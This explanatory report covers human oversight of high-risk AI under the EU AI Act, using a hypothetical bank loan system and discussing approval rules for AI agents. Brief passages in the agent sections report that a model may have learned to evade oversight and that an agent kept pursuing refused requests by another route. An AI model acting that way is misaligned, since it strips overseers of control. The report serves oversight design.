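# Human oversight of high-risk AI systems in use, and the evidence that shows it

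## What the EU rules require and who must comply

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch the system while it works and can correct, overrule or stop it. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes such oversight a legal duty for some systems. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and grades AI systems by the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans nine practices, imposes few or no obligations on most systems, and sets its longest list of obligations for those it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people can oversee high-risk systems, Article 13 governs the instructions that come with them, and Article 26 governs the organisations that use them.

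A hypothetical bank receives 600 consumer loan applications a day. It has bought an AI assessment system from a software company, which built the system on a third company's general-purpose language model. The system recommends granting or refusing each loan, and the bank's loan officers use its recommendations.

The software company is the *provider* because it develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The bank is the *deployer* because it uses the system under its own authority. The Act also calls the third company a provider, of a general-purpose model, so this report calls it the *model supplier* to avoid confusion. The loan officers whom the bank assigns to watch the system are its *overseers*. They *override* an output when they disregard, change or reverse it.

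### Which systems are high-risk

A system counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by an EU safety law listed in Annex I and must be checked by an outside body before sale. Software for robot-assisted surgery is an example. A system also counts as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, includes CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring that can deny people a loan among these uses, so the bank's system is high-risk. The rules make an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) asks how far this exception extends for the whole financial sector, since banks often run fraud checks and credit checks on the same applicant.

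Classification depends on the *intended purpose*, meaning the use that the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. DLA Piper points out that many sellers of general-purpose AI name recruitment and public-sector decisions in their marketing. The model supplier in the loan example therefore has reason to check which uses its own marketing promotes.

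The bank can also become a provider. Under Article 25 of the Act, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if the bank had used an ordinary office chatbot for loan applications instead of the software company's system, it would have changed the chatbot's purpose and would have to meet all the Act's requirements for providers, including the design duty in Article 14.

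Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026), because a person at the end of the process does not change what the system is for. The way people use a system can still help to show that it qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3), as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. This exemption covers Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already finished. Software that only sorted the bank's incoming documents by type might qualify, but the loan system cannot, because the exemption is never open to systems that profile people. Under EU data-protection law, an automated evaluation of someone's finances is profiling.

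All this rests on draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026. The consultation was extended from 23 June to 23 July, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* gives the end of 2026 as the target for adoption, but by early December no final version appears to have been published. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nonetheless treats the draft as a strong sign of the approach national authorities will take. A larger limitation for oversight is that the draft covers only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission has announced separate guidelines on meeting the requirements that follow from that status.

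### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after amendments that did not change this article.

Under paragraph 1, providers must design and develop a high-risk system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Because this duty concerns design, it applies to the software company before the bank has assigned any loan officers. Even thorough testing before launch does not fulfil it, because people must be able to oversee the system throughout its use.

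Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For a loan applicant the risk is mostly to rights, such as a discriminatory refusal. Oversight has to address risks from both intended use and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Running small-business applications through a system meant for consumer loans would probably be such misuse. The paragraph emphasises risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and accuracy. Oversight is therefore an addition to those requirements, and a provider cannot rely on loan officers to make up for an inaccurate credit model.

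Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the loan example, a screen that shows the applicant's documents next to the recommendation is a built-in measure, while a limit on how many applications an officer may handle per hour is a measure for the bank to carry out. The provider must identify either kind of measure before the system goes on the market.

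Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do.

| Ability under paragraph 4 | What it could mean at the bank |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | An officer knows that the system does poorly with irregular incomes, and notices when refusals jump from one week to the next |
| (b) Remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | An officer knows that a confident recommendation invites agreement |
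| (c) Interpret the output correctly | An officer knows whether a score of 72 is a probability of repayment or a rank among applicants |
| (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An officer can grant a loan that the system recommends refusing, and the applicant receives the officer's decision |
| (e) Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure | Someone on duty can stop the system, and waiting applications go to staff instead of ending in automatic refusals |

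These abilities are of very different kinds. An engineer can quickly test whether an override or a stop button works. Understanding, wariness and correct interpretation are states of mind that the provider can only make possible, which is why the paragraph uses the verb "enabled". Point (b) requires only that overseers be aware of automation bias, so an officer who has taken a course on it and still accepts every recommendation could satisfy the letter of the rule. Experiments are needed to determine whether awareness reduces the bias.

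Because point (d) applies "in any particular situation", the officer must be able to override the system on the application they are handling. A power to switch to a different scoring system next quarter would not meet this requirement. If every override required two managers' signatures and a week's delay, the bank would have a hard time arguing that its officers were free to decide.

The first four paragraphs of Article 14 do not require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. Other law may, since EU data-protection law separately restricts decisions that a machine takes alone. The only such rule in Article 14 is paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification, meaning systems that identify people at a distance without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least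 two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The word "separately" suggests that each person must check the match independently, rather than one countersigning the other's decision. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule where lawmakers consider it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the settings where a false match can do a person the most harm.

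### What the bank receives and what it must do

The loan officers can understand a system's limits only if somebody explains them, which is the purpose of the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out what these instructions must contain. They must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and the deployer must be able to understand them. They must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider measured and expects, and the known circumstances that could lower it. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people. They must describe the oversight measures under Article 14, including the technical means that help the deployer interpret outputs. With usable instructions, the bank's officers would know which applicants the system tends to misjudge and what to look at before accepting a refusal. They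 would not learn this from a general instruction that a human should review all outputs.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. The bank must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the instructions. It must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A temp who has never assessed a loan lacks competence, an experienced officer who has had no instruction in the new system lacks training, and a junior who may comment on a recommendation but not reverse it lacks authority. Support is the vaguest of the four terms, but it plausibly covers time, staffing and access to someone who can answer technical questions.

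Article 26 also adds duties about the system as a whole. To the extent that the bank controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. It must monitor the system's operation and keep the provider informed. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when officers follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such products) without undue delay. It must give notice of a serious incident immediately. The bank must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. As an employer, it must tell affected staff and their representatives before it brings such a system into the workplace.

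Financial institutions are already subject to EU rules on internal governance, and a bank that complies with those rules is treated as having met the monitoring duty in Article 26. This concession covers only monitoring. It does not refer to the paragraphs that require banks to assign competent overseers with authority and to follow the instructions.

The three articles leave a gap. Article 14 uses the word "effectively", but it binds the provider as designer. Article 26 requires the bank to assign suitable people, but does not explicitly require that they succeed in catching anything. The provider's instructions connect the two articles, because the bank must use the system as instructed. If the instructions say that no officer should review more than a certain number of applications an hour, the bank must respect that limit. If they set no limit, Article 26 leaves the bank free to organise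 its own resources, and the strongest remaining argument against an absurd workload is that the officers lack "the necessary support". A provider that wants sales has some incentive to write instructions that demand little of its customers, but this is limited by its own duty to show that people can effectively oversee its system.

Deployers often overlook their own obligations. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, a practitioner reports repeatedly finding the same gaps among users of Annex III systems, starting with the belief that compliance is the vendor's job. The practitioner judges a deployer by whether it can produce evidence of how staff use each system, monitor it and escalate problems. This is one adviser's experience and includes no figures, but the misunderstanding is plausible because most of the Act's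 text on high-risk systems concerns providers.

### What "effectively" leaves open

The only number in Article 14 is the two people required by paragraph 5. The article sets no share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch, no minimum time per case and no method of testing. Compliance depends almost entirely on the meaning of "effectively", which the Act does not define.

The reading of "effectively" that fits the text best is that overseers must have a real ability to notice a wrong output and act on it under the conditions in which they actually work. The wording counts against a weaker reading, under which the deployer only has to appoint and train somebody, because paragraph 1 requires that people *can* effectively oversee the system and paragraph 4 lists abilities. A stricter reading would judge oversight by its results, so that oversight which lets most wrongful refusals through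 is ineffective even if the officers could have stopped them. Paragraph 2 gives this some support because it aims to prevent or minimise risk, but it does not require any level of success.

Having a person present is not enough to meet those conditions. Suppose the bank divides the 600 daily recommendations among three officers, each with seven hours for the task. They have about two minutes per application. The officers are at their desks all day and the override button works. In two minutes, an officer might spot a mistyped income, but is unlikely to work out why the system marked down an applicant's employment history, let alone notice that it does so more often for one group than for another.

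Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system, but that the output does not show whether the person has this ability, which decays when the system is good. In Bauer's view, a regulator sees only procedure, such as a record that the deployer assigned and trained someone, which is poor evidence of ability. A provider can certify the ability only by promising to pay if things go wrong. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, and the paper is a formal model of how courts treat such promises, with no data on how oversight works in practice. The point about procedure is sound, but the claim that nobody can verify the ability goes too far, since a bank can plant known errors among its cases and count how many the officers catch. Bauer also describes the draft classification guidelines as denying an exemption when the person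 cannot in fact overturn the output. The draft is stricter, because a requirement for human involvement does not by itself exempt a system, even if the person has full power to overturn the output.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the five abilities in paragraph 4. The cautious reading is that each ability can be more or less demanding according to the risk, but none can be dropped. A provider might argue instead that it can leave one out, such as the stop function, because the system only makes recommendations. The structure of the article favours the cautious reading, since the phrase does not qualify the duty in paragraph 1, and it is difficult to see how people could effectively oversee a system they cannot halt. What each ability requires can still vary widely. A stop procedure that takes ten minutes may be enough if an officer deals with every recommendation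 before it reaches an applicant, but it is not enough if refusals go out automatically within seconds.

For now the provider makes these judgements first, and the authorities and courts review them later.

### When the duties start, and the missing standards

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed them shortly beforehand through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the bank's, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in products under Annex I, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Bauer observes that until then, whether the human fallback is real depends on contracts, if it depends on anything.

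According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system already on the EU market before the start date of 2 December 2027 comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the system has not been modified. A private bank that bought its loan system in mid-2027 could therefore use it for years without having to comply with Articles 13, 14 and 26, as long as nobody substantially modified it.

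This proviso matters a great deal for a system built on someone else's model, because the supplier may replace the model several times a year. It is unclear when such a replacement counts as a modification that triggers the duties. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification gives some guidance. It covers a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check against the Act's requirements before marketing) and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider that plans for model updates in that assessment, and lists them in the instructions as Article 13 requires, has a better argument that an update is routine than one that learns of the update from the supplier's announcement.

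The Omnibus also changed who supervises some of these systems. Orrick reports that the AI Office, a body within the Commission, now supervises a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group makes both. The AI Office would generally supervise a recruitment tool that a model developer builds on its own model, while national authorities would still supervise one that an independent software house builds on the same model.

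One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A *harmonised standard* is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once a reference to it appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities start by assuming the system meets the corresponding requirement. Such a standard is the obvious place to look for detail on a word as open as "effectively". The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set of standards in May 2023, and its *General FAQ* lists human oversight, record keeping and transparency among the subjects. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for providers, and were still developing the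 rest.

Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it under the heading "AI trustworthiness framework" with separate drafts on logging (prEN 18229-1) and transparency (prEN 18229-2). The German standards institute published the oversight draft as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The logging draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and has a listed publication date of 30 May 2027. If that date holds, providers will have the finished logging standard about six months before the rules for Annex III systems apply, but the earlier deadlines give little reason to rely on it.

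The bank will still have unanswered questions after the oversight standard is published. DIN describes the standard as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and as not specific to any sector. It is therefore mainly for the software company, and it has to suit both credit scoring and exam marking, so it is unlikely to include a caseload limit for loan officers.

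The way the standards bodies work has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the process more transparent, after a complaint by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

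## Deciding where a person approves, monitors or can stop the system

The bank has to decide what happens to a recommendation when no officer acts on it. If the application waits until an officer approves it, the officer is a *human in the loop*. If the recommendation takes effect unless an officer steps in, the officer is a *human on the loop*. Someone at the bank must also decide whether to use the system, for which applicants and until when. The Spanish AI regulator, AESIA (2025), calls this person the *human in command* in its guide to human oversight.

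Command can be combined with either approval or monitoring, and AESIA holds that it always applies. The head of consumer lending could exercise it without reading any applications, for instance by deciding not to use the system for self-employed applicants or by withdrawing the system after an unexplained jump in refusals. But command alone would not protect an individual applicant from a wrong refusal, so the bank still has to choose between approval and monitoring.

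Article 14 leaves open whether a person approves, monitors or can stop the system, except for remote biometric identification. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says the choice depends on the risk assessment, and that a person must approve in advance only where the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. AESIA leaves the decision to the deployer and expects the provider to build the technical means for it. The bank should therefore ask the software company which options its product supports before buying it, because a staff policy cannot add an approval step to a product that can only send refusals automatically.

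### Whether approval counts as oversight

AESIA's guide, which is not legally binding, usually recommends that a person approve each action in high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. It does not particularly recommend human-on-the-loop arrangements for such uses, because the effect on people's rights may be hard to reverse. In an example close to the loan case, a system proposes how much aid a family should receive, and a public official checks every proposal against the family's economic and social information. AESIA recommends this because the decision matters a great deal to the family and nothing requires it to be immediate. Both reasons also apply to a consumer loan. However, AESIA acknowledges that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and its guide gives no method for determining when that is the case.

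Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish human roles by their causal place in a process. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if it runs by default but they can redirect it. Someone whose signature is compulsory is therefore in the loop, however routine signing has become. On their account, oversight is by nature the role of a person on the loop, because an overseer is someone prepared and positioned to monitor a process and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A bank officer who must click "approve" on every application is part of the process, and if the officer clicks without exercising judgement, the bank has a human in the loop but no oversight.

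This disagreement is partly about what "on the loop" means. AESIA uses the term for correction after the system has acted, while Baum and Laux also use it for someone who can veto an output before it takes effect. Suppose the system prepares refusal letters in the morning and posts them at five o'clock unless an officer withdraws them. The officer has an *intervention window* of several hours to stop a wrong refusal before the applicant hears of it, so AESIA's worry about irreversible effects applies much less here. The weakness is that if the officer is off sick, the letters go out unread, whereas under an approval rule they would pile up until someone noticed.

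The claim that oversight is always monitoring fits the AI Act less well, though Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms. Article 14's oversight measures include the two-person check for biometric identification, which is an approval step. The article's warning about automation bias applies particularly to systems that make recommendations for people's decisions, which suggests that the drafters expected those people to be overseers too. Baum and Laux accept that one person can be both decision-maker and overseer, but they think this creates conflicts and bias that the design has to counteract.

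Data-protection law gives the bank a further reason to have a person approve decisions, at least refusals. Baum and Laux observe that the law's restriction on decisions "based solely on automated processing" is most naturally read as requiring a person inside the process. They also cite *SCHUFA*, in which the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A bank that let refusals go out unless someone intervened could therefore be in legal difficulty, even if its monitoring were excellent. Having an officer sign whatever the score implies may not solve the problem either.

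For the loan system, AESIA's default is better, and Baum and Laux identify how it is most likely to fail. The bank should require an officer to approve each refusal before it goes out, and have someone else check whether the officer exercises any judgement in doing so.

### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes at least three layers of oversight where that other person could work. The layers differ in what people watch and what they can change.

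In *real-time oversight*, the overseer halts, changes or overrides a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. At the bank, the loan officer does this when reviewing an individual application.

*Systemic oversight* deals with patterns across many outputs by changing the system, the task or the organisation. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a designer who notices that a model's performance is drifting and eventually retrains it. The bank might assign an analyst to compare refusal rates every week. Suppose the system refuses 28% of applicants under 25 and 20% of older applicants with similar finances. Each refusal could look reasonable to the officer handling it, so only someone who sees the totals would find the difference. The analyst probably cannot retrain the model, so the bank also needs an agreed way of getting the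 software company to act.

*Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual obligations. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to demand that the developer retrain a model. The bank's compliance officer might find that loan officers handle twice as many applications an hour as the provider's instructions allow, and order the bank to add staff or send fewer applications through the system.

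People in each layer need information from the others. If a loan officer overrides six refusals of seasonal workers in one week, the analyst needs to know about the pattern, which the bank will miss if it treats each override as a finished case. The layers are roles, so one person can fill more than one. This is convenient for a small lender, but it removes the independent check if the officer who approves refusals also judges whether those approvals are sound. Adding people does not automatically help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

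The framework came out of a research seminar in 2025, and its authors tried it on four cases by filling in a template. Filling in the template can reveal a missing duty, but it does not show that layered oversight prevents more harm than a single layer. Baum and Laux, who recommend the same layers as a remedy for the officer's double role, also co-wrote the framework, so the two papers are not independent support for layered oversight.

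### What it takes to review 600 applications

Suppose an officer needs four minutes to read an application, compare it with the recommendation and decide. Reviewing 600 applications a day then takes 40 hours. An officer who reviews for 7.5 hours a day gets through about 112, so the bank needs six officers. With five, it would fall behind by about 38 applications a day, or nearly 190 a week.

| Time per application | Review hours per day | Officers needed at 7.5 hours each |
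|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 7.5 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 20 | 2.7 |
| 4 minutes | 40 | 5.3 |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 13.3 |

A bank that assigns a single reviewer therefore allows 45 seconds per application, even if its policy requires careful review. Even the larger figures are optimistic, because they leave out holidays, training, breaks and calls to applicants. The four minutes is also an assumption, so the bank should time its own officers on real applications before relying on it.

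The bank could still follow AESIA's recommendation in this case. If an officer needs half an hour to assess an application without the system, 600 applications need 40 officers. A bank that employs six officers to check the system's recommendations therefore still saves most of the labour. Approving every output becomes unrealistic at much higher volumes, or when the bank has already counted on saving all of that labour.

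Many organisations will instead send only some outputs to a person, which is known as risk-based routing. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a score close to the decision threshold, where a wrong outcome is more likely. Besanson (2026) proposes *SARC*, a design for controlling AI agents, and suggests passing denials to a person in systems that govern access to essential services. The bank has good reason to use both criteria for credit. If a typing error turned a monthly income of €2,400 into €240, the score would fall far below the threshold, and a rule that selected only borderline scores would not send the refusal to a person.

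Suppose the system recommends 150 refusals and 450 grants on a typical day, and 50 of the grants are borderline. If officers reviewed only the refusals and the borderline grants, they would have 200 applications to review instead of 600. At four minutes each, this would take 13.3 hours, which two officers can manage. Or the bank could keep all six officers and give them 13.5 minutes per application, enough time to ring an employer or question an odd entry.

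Nobody would look at the other 400 grants. A wrong grant can leave a borrower with a debt they cannot repay, and the system may make one with high confidence, for instance because it misread €2,400 as €24,000. If 2% of these grants are wrong, eight go out unreviewed each day. The bank could have officers review 20 of the 400 at random, which adds 80 minutes of work. Over 20 working days they would check 400 grants and find about eight wrong ones, if they recognised every error. This is enough to alert the bank to a problem, but about 152 other wrong grants would have gone out in the same period. Random checks are therefore a form of systemic oversight and do little to protect individual borrowers.

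Routing also moves much of the decision to whoever sets the criteria. Baum and Laux call this *anticipatory* oversight, in which a person limits in advance what the system may do alone and revises the limits after seeing how it behaves. A badly chosen limit affects every application it covers, so the bank needs to review the criteria as seriously as it reviews refusals.

### Approval rules for agents

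An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task through a sequence of actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and chooses the next action as it goes. If the software company turned the loan system into an agent, it would ask applicants for missing payslips, query a credit register, work out what they can afford, write the letter and arrange the payment. At twelve actions per application, the bank would have 7,200 actions to approve each day. Approving each one in 20 seconds would take 40 hours, as long as reviewing every application for four minutes, and officers would spend much of that time approving routine steps such as opening files.

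The agent would save little work under such a rule, and the approvals would probably mean little. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the 97% alone does not prove carelessness. But paid testers in the company's study stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and did worse as requests accumulated. Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that replaces most approvals. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

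Even an attentive officer often lacks the information to judge a single action in isolation. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each step is ordinary, but together they may leak confidential data. They conclude that approval is useful only within a larger set of rules that determine when to ask a person and what to show them. Approval requests can also be unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In most of these, users had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

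One alternative is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products in which a person approves a plan at the start, and one in which they also approve the finished work. At the bank, an officer might approve the completed assessment before the agent sends a letter or pays out money. Another alternative is to sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a scheme in which software blocks some actions, permits low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The loan agent could query the credit register freely, could never delete an application, and would need an officer's approval to refuse one.

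Rules written in advance can be less safe than individual approvals. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach by the agent than people who approved actions as they came up. This figure comes from the first 94 participants, only 16 of whom wrote rules, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points. A bank's risk department will probably write better rules than these volunteers did, but it ought to test them before replacing approvals with them.

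#### Thresholds, time limits and default refusal

Besanson describes an approval rule for an agent that buys goods for a company. Software between the agent and the purchasing system checks the amount of each purchase order the agent proposes. Orders below €50,000 need no approval under this rule. For orders of €50,000 or more, the software holds the order and notifies the procurement managers, who have 10 minutes to respond. If a manager approves the order, it goes ahead. If a manager changes it, the software checks the new version against the rules again. If a manager refuses it, the agent has to find another plan. If nobody responds in time, the software refuses the order. The company chooses the threshold and the time limit with its lawyers and the managers concerned.

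The software has to enforce the rule from outside the model. An instruction in the prompt to ask before spending does not guarantee that the model will ask, and Nannini and colleagues warn that a model may have learned in training to evade oversight even when its instructions forbid this. A refusal also has to cover other ways of getting the same result. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach. The €50,000 rule has a similar gap because it checks each order separately. Two €30,000 orders to the same supplier would pass unless another rule adds them up.

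Blocking an action when the reviewer does not respond in time prevents silence from counting as consent. If the software approved orders on timeout instead, large ones would go through unchecked whenever the managers were busiest. With the loan agent, blocking an action is different from refusing the applicant. If an officer does not respond to a proposed refusal letter, the software should block the letter and pass the application to a member of staff. If it recorded the application as refused, the applicant would lose the loan because the bank was short of staff.

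The threshold also determines how many managers the company needs. Besanson treats the requests as a queue in which arrivals and decision times vary randomly. The average wait before a manager picks up a request is

W = P / (cμ − λ)

where λ is the number of requests per hour, c is the number of managers, μ is the number of requests each can decide per hour, and P is the probability that a new request finds them all busy. Take one manager who needs five minutes per order on average, so that μ is 12 and P is λ/12. With six orders an hour, the average wait is 0.5 / 6 of an hour, or five minutes. With nine it is 15 minutes, already longer than the 600 seconds allowed, and with eleven it is 55 minutes. A company that lowers its threshold to be more careful, without adding managers, may therefore find that the timeout makes most of the decisions.

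Besanson judges an escalation too slow when the average wait exceeds the time limit. This test is too lenient because many requests can expire even when the average wait is within the limit. With six orders an hour, the average wait is half the ten-minute limit, but the manager also needs time to decide, and some orders arrive close together. On the same assumptions, up to 37% of orders would still be undecided after ten minutes. The company should therefore count how many requests expire.

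#### What current tools lack

Nannini and colleagues argue that no existing tool for controlling agents in operation does everything Article 14 requires. The tools can check whether an action is permitted, but they do not determine, for each action as it arises, how much oversight it needs and who in the organisation has the authority to decide on it. A tool that did this would combine what is known about the type of action with live information about the case. A payment to an applicant with a clear score might need only a later check, while the same payment to an applicant near the threshold would wait for a senior officer's decision.

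They make this claim in a footnote, without surveying products, and it rests on a demanding interpretation of Article 14, which does not mention setting the level of oversight for each action. Besanson's design, published a month later, supplies part of what they describe, since it sends a held order to a named group with the power to decide. But its trigger is a fixed amount, so it treats a €60,000 order for routine supplies the same as a €60,000 order from an unknown supplier. Besanson tested the design only on simulated purchasing.

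Nannini and colleagues also want tools to hold back only the steps that depend on the pending decision, because an agent that stops completely at every request gives the organisation a reason to ask for fewer approvals. While a payment waits for an officer, the loan agent could keep filing documents and working on other applications, but it could not tell the applicant that the money was on its way. Once the officer approves, the software should check the dependent steps again before they run, in case something about the applicant has changed.

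## Preparing the overseers, their interface and the stop procedure

An approval rule helps only if the officer who applies it can recognise a wrong recommendation and change it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for this. The overseer needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation in which they must decide. They also need *self-control*, the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, and *fitting intentions*, which means they want to reduce the risks they are there to reduce.

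A loan officer lacks causal power if their override never reaches the letter-writing software, and lacks epistemic access if they cannot see the applicant's payslip. An officer who has been awake for 20 hours probably lacks self-control, and one whose bonus depends on agreeing with the system may lack fitting intentions. All four conditions are necessary, so if officers cannot see the payslip, the bank cannot make up for that by hiring more diligent people.

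Sterz and colleagues' account is conceptual. They did not test it on overseers, and they do not specify how much of each condition is enough in a given setting. They find that Article 14 reflects the first three conditions but contains almost nothing about overseers' intentions. At a bank, those intentions depend heavily on targets and managers.

### Knowing where the system goes wrong

The software company built the system on another company's model, so it may not know all the limits that its instructions have to describe. Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. If the model supplier knows that its model misreads tables in scanned documents, the agreement should ensure that the software company learns this and can warn the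 bank.

The warning has to be specific. If the instructions state that the system often misses part of the income of applicants with two employers, the officer knows to add up the payslips.

The bank is responsible for training, which AESIA wants to cover the system's design, the monitoring screens and the bank's own procedures, with an assessment to confirm that people have learned the material. AESIA also asks for particular attention to training whenever there is a new version of the data or model, so a yearly course is not enough if the model changes every three months. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who encounter system errors in training become better at spotting them later, which is a reason to include real examples of wrong recommendations.

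The Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 4, the Act's general rule on AI literacy. The new text, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires companies to support their staff's AI literacy but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The training duty in Article 26 remains, so the bank should still train its overseers.

A manager can find out whether the training worked by asking each officer separately which applications the system handles badly, then comparing the answers with the instructions. If officers have never heard of the problem with two employers, the warning was lost somewhere between the instructions and the officers. The manager can also check how often officers override the system. If they override it no more often on the applications it is known to handle badly than on others, they are probably not using the information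 in the instructions.

Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. The bank could have each of its six officers assess two applications a week without the system. At half an hour per application, this would take six hours a week in total and maintain a skill the bank will need when it has to stop the system.

### What the officer sees

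Gaube and colleagues identify three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information is available, the overseer notices it, and they interpret it correctly. For example, a payslip in a separate archive is not available during the review, while one on the fourth tab of the review screen is available, but a busy officer may not notice that it contradicts the income the system used.

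According to AESIA, the provider supplies the screen, and people without technical training must be able to understand it. In AESIA's example of family aid, officials should be able to see how accurate the system's predictions have been and whether it treats similar families alike. For the loan system, showing each extracted figure beside its source document would help most. An officer could then see at once that €2,400 had become €240. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 mentions understanding the output but not the input, although the input can matter just as much.

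Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had people try overseeing an AI system and then asked what they wanted from an oversight screen. The twelve participants, aged 20 to 32, came from computer science and psychology, and all had marked student work before. They met in four groups of three for two sessions of two hours each. In the first session, they had 20 minutes to check the marks that OpenAI's o4-mini had given to student answers, with 41 answers to each of two exercises, and then discussed the experience. In the second, they designed a better interface on paper.

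In all four groups, participants began by marking the tests again themselves. One psychologist knew the job was to oversee the AI, but said the layout of the answers had brought back old marking habits. Participants found this inefficient and frustrating. They also had too little time for it, with 82 answers to mark in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds each.

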